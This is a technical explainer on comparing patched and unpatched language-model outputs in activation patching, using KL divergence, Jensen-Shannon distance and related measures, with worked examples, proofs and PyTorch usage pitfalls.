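# KL Divergence and Jensen-Shannon Distance for Comparing Patched and Unpatched Language Models

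## What is compared when a model is patched

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and replaces the same activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the replaced part helps determine how the network responds to the difference between the two inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, use the technique mostly on language models.

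How to measure the change is a separate choice. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which makes tens of thousands of numbers, and most patching work reduces these to a single score for one or two tokens. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance, two measures from information theory, compare all of the probabilities.

### From logits to a distribution

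A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum over every token w in the vocabulary.

The transformer introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) already used a learned linear map to produce the logits and softmax to convert them to next-token probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are about 30, 15, 4 and 1. These add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02.

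Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A single logit therefore has no meaning on its own, but the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) sets out both facts formally. In the example, the first two logits differ by 0.69, which is ln 2, so the first token is twice as likely as the second. Log-probabilities are logits shifted by a constant, so softmax gives the same result from either. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that this still holds after temperature scaling. Log-probabilities alone are therefore enough to compute every measure below.

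### The three runs

The standard recipe needs three passes through the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. In the clean run the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is Paris, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model gets "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is Rome, and the researcher records the output.
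3. In the patched run the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation of one component overwritten by its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that point computes as usual from the altered value.

If the model now answers Paris, the restored component probably carries information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats the third step for each component of interest, such as each attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and plots which ones had an effect.

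An earlier, influential version, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), used no second prompt. It corrupted the clean prompt by adding random noise to the internal representation of the prompt's subject. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise cut the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one internal state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Zhang and Nanda later gave tentative evidence that such noise puts the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommend swapping in a similar prompt instead.

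Patching with a swapped prompt can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. A component that makes the model predict a city after "is in" does so for both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so copying its activation from one prompt to the other changes little.

Activations can be copied in either direction. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what restores the behaviour, while noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as a test of whether the copied activations suffice for the behaviour and noising as a test of whether the behaviour needs them. They stress that neither result implies the other.

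Suppose component C in a small circuit gives the right output only when both A and B feed it clean values. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. Noising one component at a time therefore finds both A and B, while denoising one at a time finds neither. If C needs only one of the two inputs, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup attention heads as a real example of this second case. These heads take over much of a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it.

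The direction of patching varies between studies. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which applies patching to the reward models that score other models' answers, uses noising by default. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches in both directions, in three small open models on 512 held-out test questions. Zhang and Nanda tested only clean-into-corrupted patching, so their findings about metrics cover only that direction, though people cite them for patching in general.

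### Measures of the output

The most common measures use the model's output for one token or a pair of tokens. Here p is the distribution from the reference run, q is the distribution from the patched run, r is the correct answer, and r′ is a chosen wrong answer.

- The top choice is the token to which the patched model gives the most probability, argmax q(v).
- The probability metric is the share that goes to the correct answer, q(r).
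- The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, z(r) − z(r′), which equals ln(q(r) / q(r′)).

Two more measures compare a pair of runs directly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses both to compare compressed models with their originals, and both apply unchanged to patching.

- The flip rate is the share of positions at which the top choice differs between the runs: (1/T) Σ 1[argmax p ≠ argmax q], where the sum runs over T positions and the bracket counts 1 for a difference and 0 otherwise.
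- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, taken over all tokens. It is the share of the probability that moved, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

Felicio computes both with teacher forcing, which means scoring the two models on the same fixed text, so at each position both are given the same preceding words. At a single position, the flip rate can only be 0 or 1.

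Each single-token measure has known quirks. The top choice either changes or stays the same, so a component responsible for a third of an effect may appear to contribute nothing. Probability responds unevenly to changes in a logit. The post version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The guide favors the logit difference because a transformer's components add their contributions together, and a contribution of fixed size shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, which is useful when the question is only about Paris against Rome, but the measure carries no information about any third token.

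### A running example

The numbers below are invented and simple enough to check by hand. The vocabulary is reduced to Paris, Rome, London and "other", which combines all remaining tokens. The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt, with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run.

| Run | Paris | Rome | London | other | Top choice | Paris–Rome logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
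| Clean | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Paris | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Rome | −ln 7 ≈ −1.95 |
| Patched | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 | Paris | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The patch restored the clean run's top choice and its exact Paris–Rome logit difference, since Paris is twice as likely as Rome in both runs. But the two distributions still differ. Compared with the clean run, the probability of Paris is 0.20 lower, Rome is 0.10 lower, and London is 0.30 higher. The total variation is ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30.

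The probability of Paris partly reveals this, since it is 0.40 in the patched run and 0.60 in the clean run, but it doesn't show where the missing 0.20 went. The logit difference between Paris and London would have revealed the problem, since it falls from 2.01 to 0.05. But the logit difference requires choosing both tokens in advance, and someone studying the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum would have no reason to choose London.

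The example is also deliberately atypical. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the output of a patched run typically lies somewhere between the outputs of the two unpatched runs. In the table, the patched value for Paris does, but the value for London, 0.38, is well above both of its unpatched values, and the value for Rome, 0.20, is below both. The example shows only that this can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

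Zhang and Nanda report that on their 145 pairs of factual prompts, GPT-2 XL puts an average of 49.0% of its probability on the correct token, with an average logit difference of 6.85. A difference of that size corresponds to odds of roughly 940 to 1 favoring the correct token over the paired wrong answer. The wrong answer therefore typically gets almost no probability, and about half of the probability is on tokens that the logit difference leaves out.

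*Test, then Route* (2026) patches models on questions with two possible labels, A and B. It counts a changed answer only if the two labels still have a combined probability of at least 0.30 after patching. This excludes patches that wreck the output but happen to leave one label slightly ahead of the other. The patched run in the table would pass because Paris and Rome have a combined probability of 0.60, down from 0.90 in the clean run.

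Grouping the remaining tokens into "other" can also understate total variation, but never overstate it, because shifts between tokens within the group cancel out. Felicio keeps the 64 most likely tokens separate and groups the rest, and finds that the full-vocabulary figure is larger by a median factor of only 1.001. The underestimate could be much larger with three named tokens.

### How much changed, and how much came back

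There are two natural things to compare a patched run with, and they answer different questions. The unpatched run has the same prompt without the intervention, so comparing against it measures how much the intervention changed. Comparing against the clean run measures how closely the patched model reproduces the original behaviour. In the example the unpatched run is the corrupted one, and the total variations are:

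| Comparison | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Patched against unpatched (corrupted) | 0.53 |
| Patched against clean | 0.30 |
| Corrupted against clean, before any patch | 0.50 |

The patch moved the output by 0.53, slightly more than the distance between the two prompts' outputs, but left it 0.30 from the clean output. A large change may not restore the clean output at all. For example, a patch that broke the model and produced (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70) would move the output by 0.65, more than the patch in the table, but leave it 0.70 from the clean output, further away than before patching.

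Meng and colleagues made a related distinction for a single token. Their total effect is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run, which is 0.50 for Paris in the example. Their indirect effect is the probability in the patched run minus the probability in the corrupted run, which is 0.30. The indirect effect measures how much patching changes the probability, and it is evidence about restoration only when compared with the total effect.

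With noising, the two comparisons are the same, because the patched run uses the clean prompt and the clean run is therefore the unpatched run. A single number measures both the size of the change and the distance from clean behaviour. To learn whether the patch produced the corrupted prompt's answer or only disrupted the clean prompt's answer, the researcher also has to compare the patched output with the corrupted run.

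Recent work uses both kinds of comparison. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) steers models by adding vectors to a few activations and judges each intervention on two separate sets of prompts. On the target prompts, where the intervention is meant to change the output, it measures how far the patched output still is from the desired one, which in paired tasks comes from the clean prompt. On unrelated prompts, it measures how far the patched output has moved from the unpatched one and treats that movement as damage. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) studies models made by adding together the weight changes of separately fine-tuned models. It also checks interventions for damage against the unpatched run. Its checks on the first generated token include whether the top choice is the same in both runs and how much the two distributions differ in Jensen-Shannon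 divergence.

A small difference between patched and unpatched outputs is the desired result in Zhu's damage check, but a null result in a denoising experiment. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the run that supplied the reference distribution. Total variation is the same in either order, but KL divergence generally changes when the two distributions are swapped, so a researcher using KL has to choose an order as well as a reference.

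## Computing KL divergence and choosing its direction

KL divergence measures how much worse one distribution predicts tokens than the distribution that produced them. *On information and sufficiency* (Kullback and Leibler, 1951) extended Claude Shannon's definition of information. The measure came from the problem of discrimination, which is judging which of two distributions some data came from. KL divergence is also called "directed divergence" (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*).

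For two distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p || q) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ).

The sum runs over every token with p(v) > 0, because tokens with p(v) = 0 contribute nothing. If q(v) = 0 for any token in the sum, the divergence is infinite.

### Excess surprise

The surprise of a token under q is −ln q(v). It is 0 for a token that q makes certain, 0.69 nats for a token at 50%, and 4.6 nats for a token at 1%. If tokens come from p, the average surprise under q is the cross-entropy,

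H(p, q) = −Σ p(v) ln q(v).

Some of that surprise is unavoidable because draws from p are random. Even when p is used to predict them, the average surprise is the entropy H(p). KL divergence is the remainder: KL(p || q) = H(p, q) − H(p).

In the running example, the clean distribution has an entropy of 0.948 nats. Tokens drawn from it have an average surprisal of 1.188 nats under the patched distribution. The difference, KL(clean || patched), is 0.240 nats, or 0.347 bits.

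Cross-entropy is also the usual training loss for language models. For one prompt and a fixed reference distribution p, the entropy H(p) is constant, so cross-entropy and forward KL rank patches in the same order. Across prompts, the rankings can differ because H(p) depends on how predictable the next token is. Cross-entropy mixes this variation with the effect of the patch, and subtracting H(p) removes it.

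KL divergence can also be read as a measure of evidence, which is closer to the original statistical problem. Each token v is evidence about which model produced it, and ln(p(v) / q(v)) is the strength of that evidence in favor of p. KL(p || q) is the average strength per token when p is the source. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3.0 nats. At 0.240 nats per token, someone repeatedly sampling the clean model's next token would need 12 or 13 samples, on average, to build up that much evidence that the samples did not come from the patched model.

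### Why KL is never negative

This fact, Gibbs' inequality, has a short proof. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, because the straight line x − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at x = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. Setting x = q(v)/p(v), multiplying by p(v) and reversing the sign gives, for each token,

p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ) ≥ p(v) − q(v).

Summing over the tokens with p(v) > 0 turns the left side into KL(p || q). On the right, the p(v) sum to 1 and the q(v) sum to at most 1, so the right side is at least 0. Equality requires q(v) = p(v) for every token, so a KL divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical.

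The inequality holds only for the sum. Individual terms are negative wherever q(v) is larger than p(v), so interpreting them token by token is harder than it seems.

### Why KL is not a distance

KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Its value can change when the two distributions are swapped, and it can violate the triangle inequality, meaning that the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R can add up to less than the divergence from P to R.

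The example shows the first failure, since KL(clean || patched) is 0.240 nats and KL(patched || clean) is 0.349. For the second, take a weaker version of the same patch that produces (0.53, 0.26, 0.19, 0.02), roughly between the clean and patched outputs. KL(clean || intermediate) is 0.048 and KL(intermediate || patched) is 0.086. Their sum is 0.134, well below the 0.240 for KL(clean || patched). KL therefore can't be added along a chain of interventions, and two patches that each have a small KL can together have a much larger one. KL behaves more like a squared distance than a distance, as the approximation for small changes below makes precise.

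### Both directions, term by term

| Token | Clean | Patched | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.243 | −0.162 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.122 | −0.081 |
| London | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.125 | +0.592 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.240 | 0.349 |

Each token contributes p ln(p/q) to forward KL and q ln(q/p) to reverse KL, where p is its probability in the clean run and q is its probability in the patched run. For Paris, the forward term is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.60 × 0.405 = 0.243. Forward KL is positive here because Paris and Rome lost probability in the patched run, and reverse KL is positive because London gained probability after having very little in the clean run.

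London is the main reason the distributions differ in both directions of KL, although the forward column could be misread as showing that it made them more alike. A fairer breakdown, based on the proof of Gibbs' inequality, adds q(v) − p(v) to each forward term. These additions sum to zero, so the total is unchanged, and they make every term at least zero. The same works for the reverse terms with p(v) − q(v). London then accounts for 0.175 of the 0.240 nats in the forward direction and 0.292 of the 0.349 in the reverse direction.

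The adjusted terms also explain the gap between the two totals. In forward KL, a token that gains probability contributes at most the amount it gained, no matter how rare it was before. A token that loses probability can contribute without limit as the patch pushes its probability toward zero. Reverse KL limits the contribution from losses in the same way, but not the contribution from gains.

Forward and reverse KL differ greatly when a patch raises the probability of a very rare token. Suppose a patch reduces every token's probability by 5% and gives the freed probability to a token that had a probability of one in a million. Forward KL is about 0.051 nats and reverse KL about 0.49. If the token started at one in a billion, forward KL is still 0.051, but reverse KL is 0.84.

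*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) chooses reverse KL for this reason. It compares a trained model with its base model to find behaviour that training introduced and that the base model would almost never show. In its illustration, the base model is a bell curve, and the trained model is the same curve with 5% of its weight moved to an extra peak six standard deviations away. Reverse KL is then approximately 0.70 nats, while forward KL is about 0.05 nats and hardly changes if the peak moves further out. The paper also uses the fact that merging tokens into groups can never increase KL. In the running example, merging every token except London into one group leaves 0.238 nats of forward KL and 0.347 nats of reverse KL, so nearly all of the divergence in both directions comes from how much probability each model gives London.

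Reverse KL isn't always larger than forward KL. Between the clean run and the corrupted run, forward KL is 0.752 and reverse KL is 0.554. The biggest change between these runs is a drop in the probability of Paris, from 0.60 to 0.10.

### Which direction answers which question

Forward KL, with the reference first, measures how badly the patched model predicts the reference model's outputs. It is useful for checking whether a patch preserved or restored the reference model's behaviour. To search for new behaviour, a researcher can use reverse KL, which measures how unlikely the patched model's outputs are under the reference model.

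Most patching work puts the reference distribution first, whichever run supplies it. Zhang and Nanda use KL(clean || patched) and score a patch by how much it lowers that value relative to the corrupted run. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces the plain KL metric for patching to Conmy and colleagues (2023) and writes it in the same order, with the corrupted run as the reference. Zhang also puts the unpatched distribution first when using KL to check for damage on unrelated prompts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) scales down an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model by fine-tuning, and computes KL from the full-strength model to the weakened one at each output position.

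Forward KL is practical when a researcher patches hundreds of components against one reference, because it always averages under the reference distribution and so every score uses the same weights. With reverse KL the weights change from patch to patch, so two components can get different scores partly because the averages weight different tokens. Forward KL also equals the cross-entropy minus the reference's entropy, which is the same for every patch, whereas reverse KL subtracts the patched model's entropy, which changes with each patch.

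Forward KL is less sensitive to rare additions. A patch that gives a 5% chance to an answer the model would otherwise almost never produce may matter a great deal, but its forward KL is only about 0.05 nats, similar to that of many harmless shifts in probability. Reverse KL makes such a patch stand out, but it depends heavily on the exact size of tiny reference probabilities, as in the earlier example where one fell from one in a million to one in a billion. Both directions use the same two distributions, so computing the second takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at which tokens changed.

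### Small changes: half the variance of the logit shift

Many patches move the output only slightly, and for these KL takes a simple form. Let x(v) be the amount by which the patch changes the logit of token v. Softmax then gives

q(v) = p(v) exp(x(v)) / E[exp(x)],

where E means an average over tokens, weighted by the reference probabilities p. Taking the logarithm of p(v)/q(v) and averaging under p gives an exact formula:

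KL(p || q) = ln E[exp(x)] − E[x].

For small shifts, ln E[exp(x)] is approximately the mean of x plus half its variance. The means cancel, which leaves

KL(p || q) ≈ ½ Var(x), with the variance taken under p.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive both formulas in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* to study pruning, the removal of parts of a network to reduce the compute it needs. If the softmax uses a temperature T, the variance is divided by T². They also tested the approximation on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, by dropping its 14th attention layer and comparing estimated with measured KL over successive generation steps. The estimates followed the measured trend closely. The test computed probabilities directly from that layer's output, so it covers the softmax step but doesn't show how later layers would transform the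 change.

The formula gives a KL of zero when the same constant is added to every logit, because the changes then have no variance. This is correct, since softmax ignores such a shift. KL depends mostly on how unevenly the patch moves the logits of likely tokens. If Rome has a probability of 0.30 in the clean run, adding 2 to its logit produces a KL of 0.47 nats. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million produces about 0.000004 nats. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) proves that, at temperature 1, KL(p || q) is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared logit changes, however large the changes. The paper also notes that the actual value can be far below this bound for rare tokens.

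Doubling a small shift doubles every deviation from the mean and therefore quadruples the variance. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) extends this to the model's internal activations. A small push along a fixed direction in activation space changes the logits in proportion to its size, and KL grows with the square of that size. A component with four times the KL of another may therefore have only twice the effect on the logits. This is consistent with Felicio's finding that changed decisions relate to the square root of KL.

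Direction matters much less for small changes. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that KL(p || q) and KL(q || p) both equal half the same variance, up to third-order terms. The next table uses the patch's logit shift from the running example, scaled to a fraction of its full strength. At full strength, the shift is −0.405 for Paris and Rome, +1.558 for London, and 0 for "other".

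| Fraction of the shift | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00150 | 0.00158 | 0.00142 |
| 0.2 | 0.00634 | 0.00704 | 0.00569 |
| 0.5 | 0.0467 | 0.0593 | 0.0356 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.142 |

At a tenth of the patch's full strength, the three columns nearly agree. Doubling the strength multiplies forward KL by 4.2 from 0.1 to 0.2 and by 5.1 from 0.5 to 1. At full strength, the approximation gives only 59% of forward KL and 41% of reverse KL, so the patch in the example is too strong for the approximation to be accurate.

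The gap between forward and reverse KL comes from their third-order terms. *Manifold-based transformation of probability distributions* (2024) expands both in powers of the change in probability, d(v) = q(v) − p(v). Their second-order terms are the same, but the third-order term is −d³/(3p²) for forward KL and −d³/(6p²) for reverse KL. When an unlikely token gains probability, d is positive and p is small, so forward KL is lower. The expansion only works while d is smaller than p. London's gain is almost four times its original probability, so the expansion explains the first rows of the table better than the last.

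*Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) proves that reverse KL differs from half the variance by at most 0.032 times the cube of the spread, which is the largest logit change minus the smallest. In the example, the spread is 1.96, the limit is 0.243 nats, and the actual error is 0.207 nats. The same reasoning gives half that limit for forward KL. The limit is usually less informative with a real vocabulary, because the spread depends only on the tokens with the largest and smallest logit changes, and these may be so rare that they barely affect the divergence.

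### A consequence for gradient-based patching

Running a separate patched pass for every component is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. The basic estimate multiplies the gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation by the change in that activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies the errors of this estimate and adds a second-order correction.

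Whether the basic estimate works for KL depends on the choice of reference. If the unpatched run is the reference, KL starts at its minimum of zero, where its slope is zero in every direction. The basic estimate is then zero for every component, including the important ones, and only the second-order correction is informative. That correction is half the variance of the predicted logit shift.

If the reference is a different run, the slope isn't zero. This is usually the case in denoising, where the reference is the clean run. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* gives the remaining first-order term as the sum over all tokens of the logit change times (unpatched probability − reference probability). In the running example, this term predicts that the patch will lower KL(clean || ·) by 1.157 nats. The actual drop is 0.512, from 0.752 to 0.240. The predicted drop has the right sign but is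 impossible, because it would make KL negative.

A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between the two settings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses seven such steps with forward KL. Its main result, a difference in similarity between sets of attributions, was 0.06 with one step (with an uncertainty interval that included zero), 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with seven. This is consistent with a gradient that starts at zero and grows along the path between the settings, though any strongly curved measure could need several steps.

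### Computing KL from model outputs

The safest input is the log-softmax of the logits, which gives log-probabilities directly. Computing probabilities first and taking their logarithms afterwards can round very small probabilities to zero. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, both directions take four lines:

```
log_p = torch.log_softmax(reference_logits, dim=-1)
log_q = torch.log_softmax(patched_logits, dim=-1)
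forward_kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(dim=-1)
reverse_kl = (log_q.exp() * (log_q - log_p)).sum(dim=-1)
```

Summing over the vocabulary gives one KL value per position, in nats. When the true value is extremely small, rounding error can make the computed value slightly negative.

PyTorch also has a built-in function, kl_div, and it is easy to misuse. The first trap is the order of its arguments. The documentation of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* explains that the function takes the model's output first and the target second, the reverse of the mathematical notation KL(P || Q). For forward KL the patched run therefore goes first and the reference second:

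```
kl_div(log_q, log_p, log_target=True, reduction="sum")
```

This returns 0.240 for the clean and patched distributions in the example. Swapping the two arguments returns 0.349, which looks just as plausible, so the mistake can't be detected from the output alone.

The function's first argument must also be log-probabilities. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div result different from TF/Scipy implementation* got the same value from two other libraries but a different one from kl_div, and the reply pointed to this requirement. Plain probabilities in the first position give −1.279 for the example. This error is easy to notice because the result is always negative. Raw logits in the first position also give a wrong result, off by the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The second argument must be plain probabilities unless the user sets log_target=True. If it contains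 log-probabilities without that setting, the function takes logarithms of negative numbers. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* recommends log space for softmax outputs to avoid numerical problems.

The last pitfall is kl_div's default reduction, "mean", which divides the total by the number of elements, including vocabulary entries. In the example, this gives 0.060 instead of 0.240. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the result would be 50,000 times too small. According to an older version of PyTorch's documentation, the next major release would make "mean" behave like "batchmean". In the current documentation, "mean" is still the default, with a warning that it does not return the true KL divergence.

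It recommends "batchmean", which divides the total by the size of the first dimension only, so whether it gives the right number depends on the shape of the data. For a table with one row per position and one column per token, "batchmean" gives the average KL per position. If the data have three dimensions (prompts, positions and tokens), it sums over positions and averages over prompts, so 20 positions per prompt give a value 20 times the per-position average. If the input is a single distribution stored as a plain list, the first dimension is the vocabulary, and "batchmean" returns the same 0.060 as "mean". With the four-line version, averaging over positions or prompts is a separate, visible step, which avoids these problems.

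## Computing Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

KL divergence depends on direction and can be infinite. Adding the two directions together gives a symmetric measure, but the sum can still be infinite and violates the triangle inequality. *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* gives an example with two outcomes, where the first has a probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The symmetric sum is 0.270 between 0.1 and 0.3, but the values between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.2 and 0.3 add up to only 0.135.

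Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares each distribution with the average of the two. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced it as one of a family of measures that stay defined when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the other.

### The midpoint

The midpoint m is the plain average of the two probabilities for each token, m(v) = ½ (p(v) + q(v)). JSD is the average KL divergence from the two distributions to it:

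JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m).

For the clean and patched runs of the example:

| Token | Clean | Patched | Midpoint | Clean term | Patched term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.109 | −0.089 |
| Rome | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.055 | −0.045 |
| London | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.084 | +0.191 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 0.057 |

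The average of the two totals is 0.068 nats, or 0.098 bits. Swapping the runs swaps the last two columns and leaves their average unchanged, so JSD is symmetric.

JSD is also always finite. The midpoint gives every token at least half the probability that either run gives it, so the ratio p(v)/m(v) is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most ln 2. JSD is an average of such logarithms, so it is also at most ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or exactly 1 bit. It reaches that limit only when no token has nonzero probability in both runs. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, because both KL terms must then be zero.

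The divergence can also be computed from entropies, as JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ (H(p) + H(q)). In the example, the midpoint's entropy is 1.109 nats and the average entropy of the two runs is 1.041 nats, so the divergence is again 0.068 nats.

### What one token reveals about its source

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose the clean or the patched run, draws one token from that run's next-token distribution, and shows only the token. JSD is the average amount of information the token gives about which run it came from. The coin toss creates 1 bit of uncertainty, so JSD can't exceed 1 bit.

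| Token drawn | How often | Chance it came from the clean run | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.029 |
| Rome | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.029 |
| London | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.333 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

Weighting the last column by how often each token appears gives a JSD of 0.098 bits. London contributes 0.077 bits, or 78%. Unlike the KL terms, these contributions are never negative, so they need no correction to show which tokens make two runs differ.

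The best guess in this game is "clean" after Paris or Rome and "patched" after London. It is right with probability ½ (1 + total variation). The total variation here is 0.30, so the best guess is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

JSD and total variation limit each other, but loosely. Österreicher and Vajda (2003), in *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces*, prove bounds for a whole family of measures that includes JSD. If x is the total variation, their result for JSD is

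½ [ (1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) ] ≤ JSD ≤ x ln 2.

For x = 0.30, this allows a JSD anywhere from 0.046 to 0.208 nats. The lowest value occurs when, for example, one run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 and the other gives them 0.35 and 0.65. The highest occurs when the 0.30 moves from tokens that have zero probability in the patched run to tokens that had zero probability in the clean run. Equal amounts of moved probability can therefore produce very different JSDs, and the JSD is larger when the tokens involved are much more probable in one run than in the other.

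JSD can also compare more than two runs at once. Briet and Harremoes (2008) give the general formula, which subtracts the weighted average entropy of the distributions from the entropy of their weighted mixture. With equal weights, the JSD of the clean, corrupted and patched runs is 0.165 nats, and the maximum for three runs is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. A researcher could use the general formula to check whether the outputs of many patches differ noticeably before comparing them in pairs.

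### Why the square root is a distance

JSD itself fails the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. For example, an even blend of the clean and corrupted outputs, (0.35, 0.50, 0.115, 0.035), has a JSD of 0.032 from the clean run and 0.047 from the corrupted run. These add up to 0.079, less than the 0.149 between the clean and corrupted runs.

The square root does satisfy the inequality. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Österreicher and Vajda established this in the same year. The square roots in the blend example are 0.179 and 0.217, which add up to 0.395, slightly more than the direct distance of 0.386. The Jensen-Shannon distance is this square root:

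d(p, q) = √JSD(p, q).

Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, gives a detailed proof, which has two steps. The first reduces the problem to one token. A token with probability a in one run and b in the other contributes

c(a, b) = ½ a ln a + ½ b ln b − s ln s, where s = ½ (a + b),

and JSD is the sum of these contributions. If √c obeys the triangle inequality for single probabilities, the full distance does too. To see why, write the values of √c for all tokens as a list. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the ordinary length of that list, the square root of its summed squares. Every entry in the direct list is at most the sum of the corresponding entries in the two lists for the detour, and the length of a sum of lists is never more than the sum of their lengths.

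The second step proves the triangle inequality for single probabilities. Okamura uses a theorem of Schoenberg's, which shows that numbers can be placed as points in a Euclidean space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that the straight-line distance between any two is √c. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so √c does too.

Österreicher and Vajda's proof instead compares JSD with Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities, divided by √2. They show that the ratio between one token's contributions to the two squared measures changes steadily as the token's two probabilities move closer together. By an earlier theorem, this implies the triangle inequality. The ratio's extreme values also imply that the Jensen-Shannon distance is between 83% and 100% of the Hellinger distance. For the clean and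 patched runs, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.261 and the Hellinger distance is 0.266. The Jensen-Shannon distance is therefore close to an ordinary geometric distance, and the two are nearly equal for small changes.

Okamura proves that no power of JSD above ½ is a metric. Close to a given distribution, halving the size of a change cuts JSD to about a quarter, so two half-steps add up to only about half the JSD of the full step. With the square root, the two half-steps add up to about the full distance. Österreicher and Vajda use the fact that the square root is a metric to derive a weaker rule for JSD itself, which is that the JSD between two distributions is at most twice the sum of the JSDs going through a third. In the blend example, the direct JSD is 0.149, close to the limit of 0.158.

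### Placing the three runs

| Pair | JSD (nats) | Distance | Distance with base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and patched | 0.068 | 0.261 | 0.314 |
| Clean and corrupted | 0.149 | 0.386 | 0.464 |
| Patched and corrupted | 0.151 | 0.388 | 0.467 |

As with total variation, the patch left the corrupted output without arriving at the clean one.

The triangle inequality makes such comparisons meaningful. With the first two rows alone, it implies that the distance between the patched and corrupted runs is between 0.125 and 0.647. If a patched output lay directly between the clean and corrupted outputs, its distances to them would add up to about 0.386. The sum is 0.395 for the even blend but 0.650 for the patched run. Much of the patch's effect was therefore a change other than movement from the corrupted output toward the clean one, in this case an increase in the probability of London.

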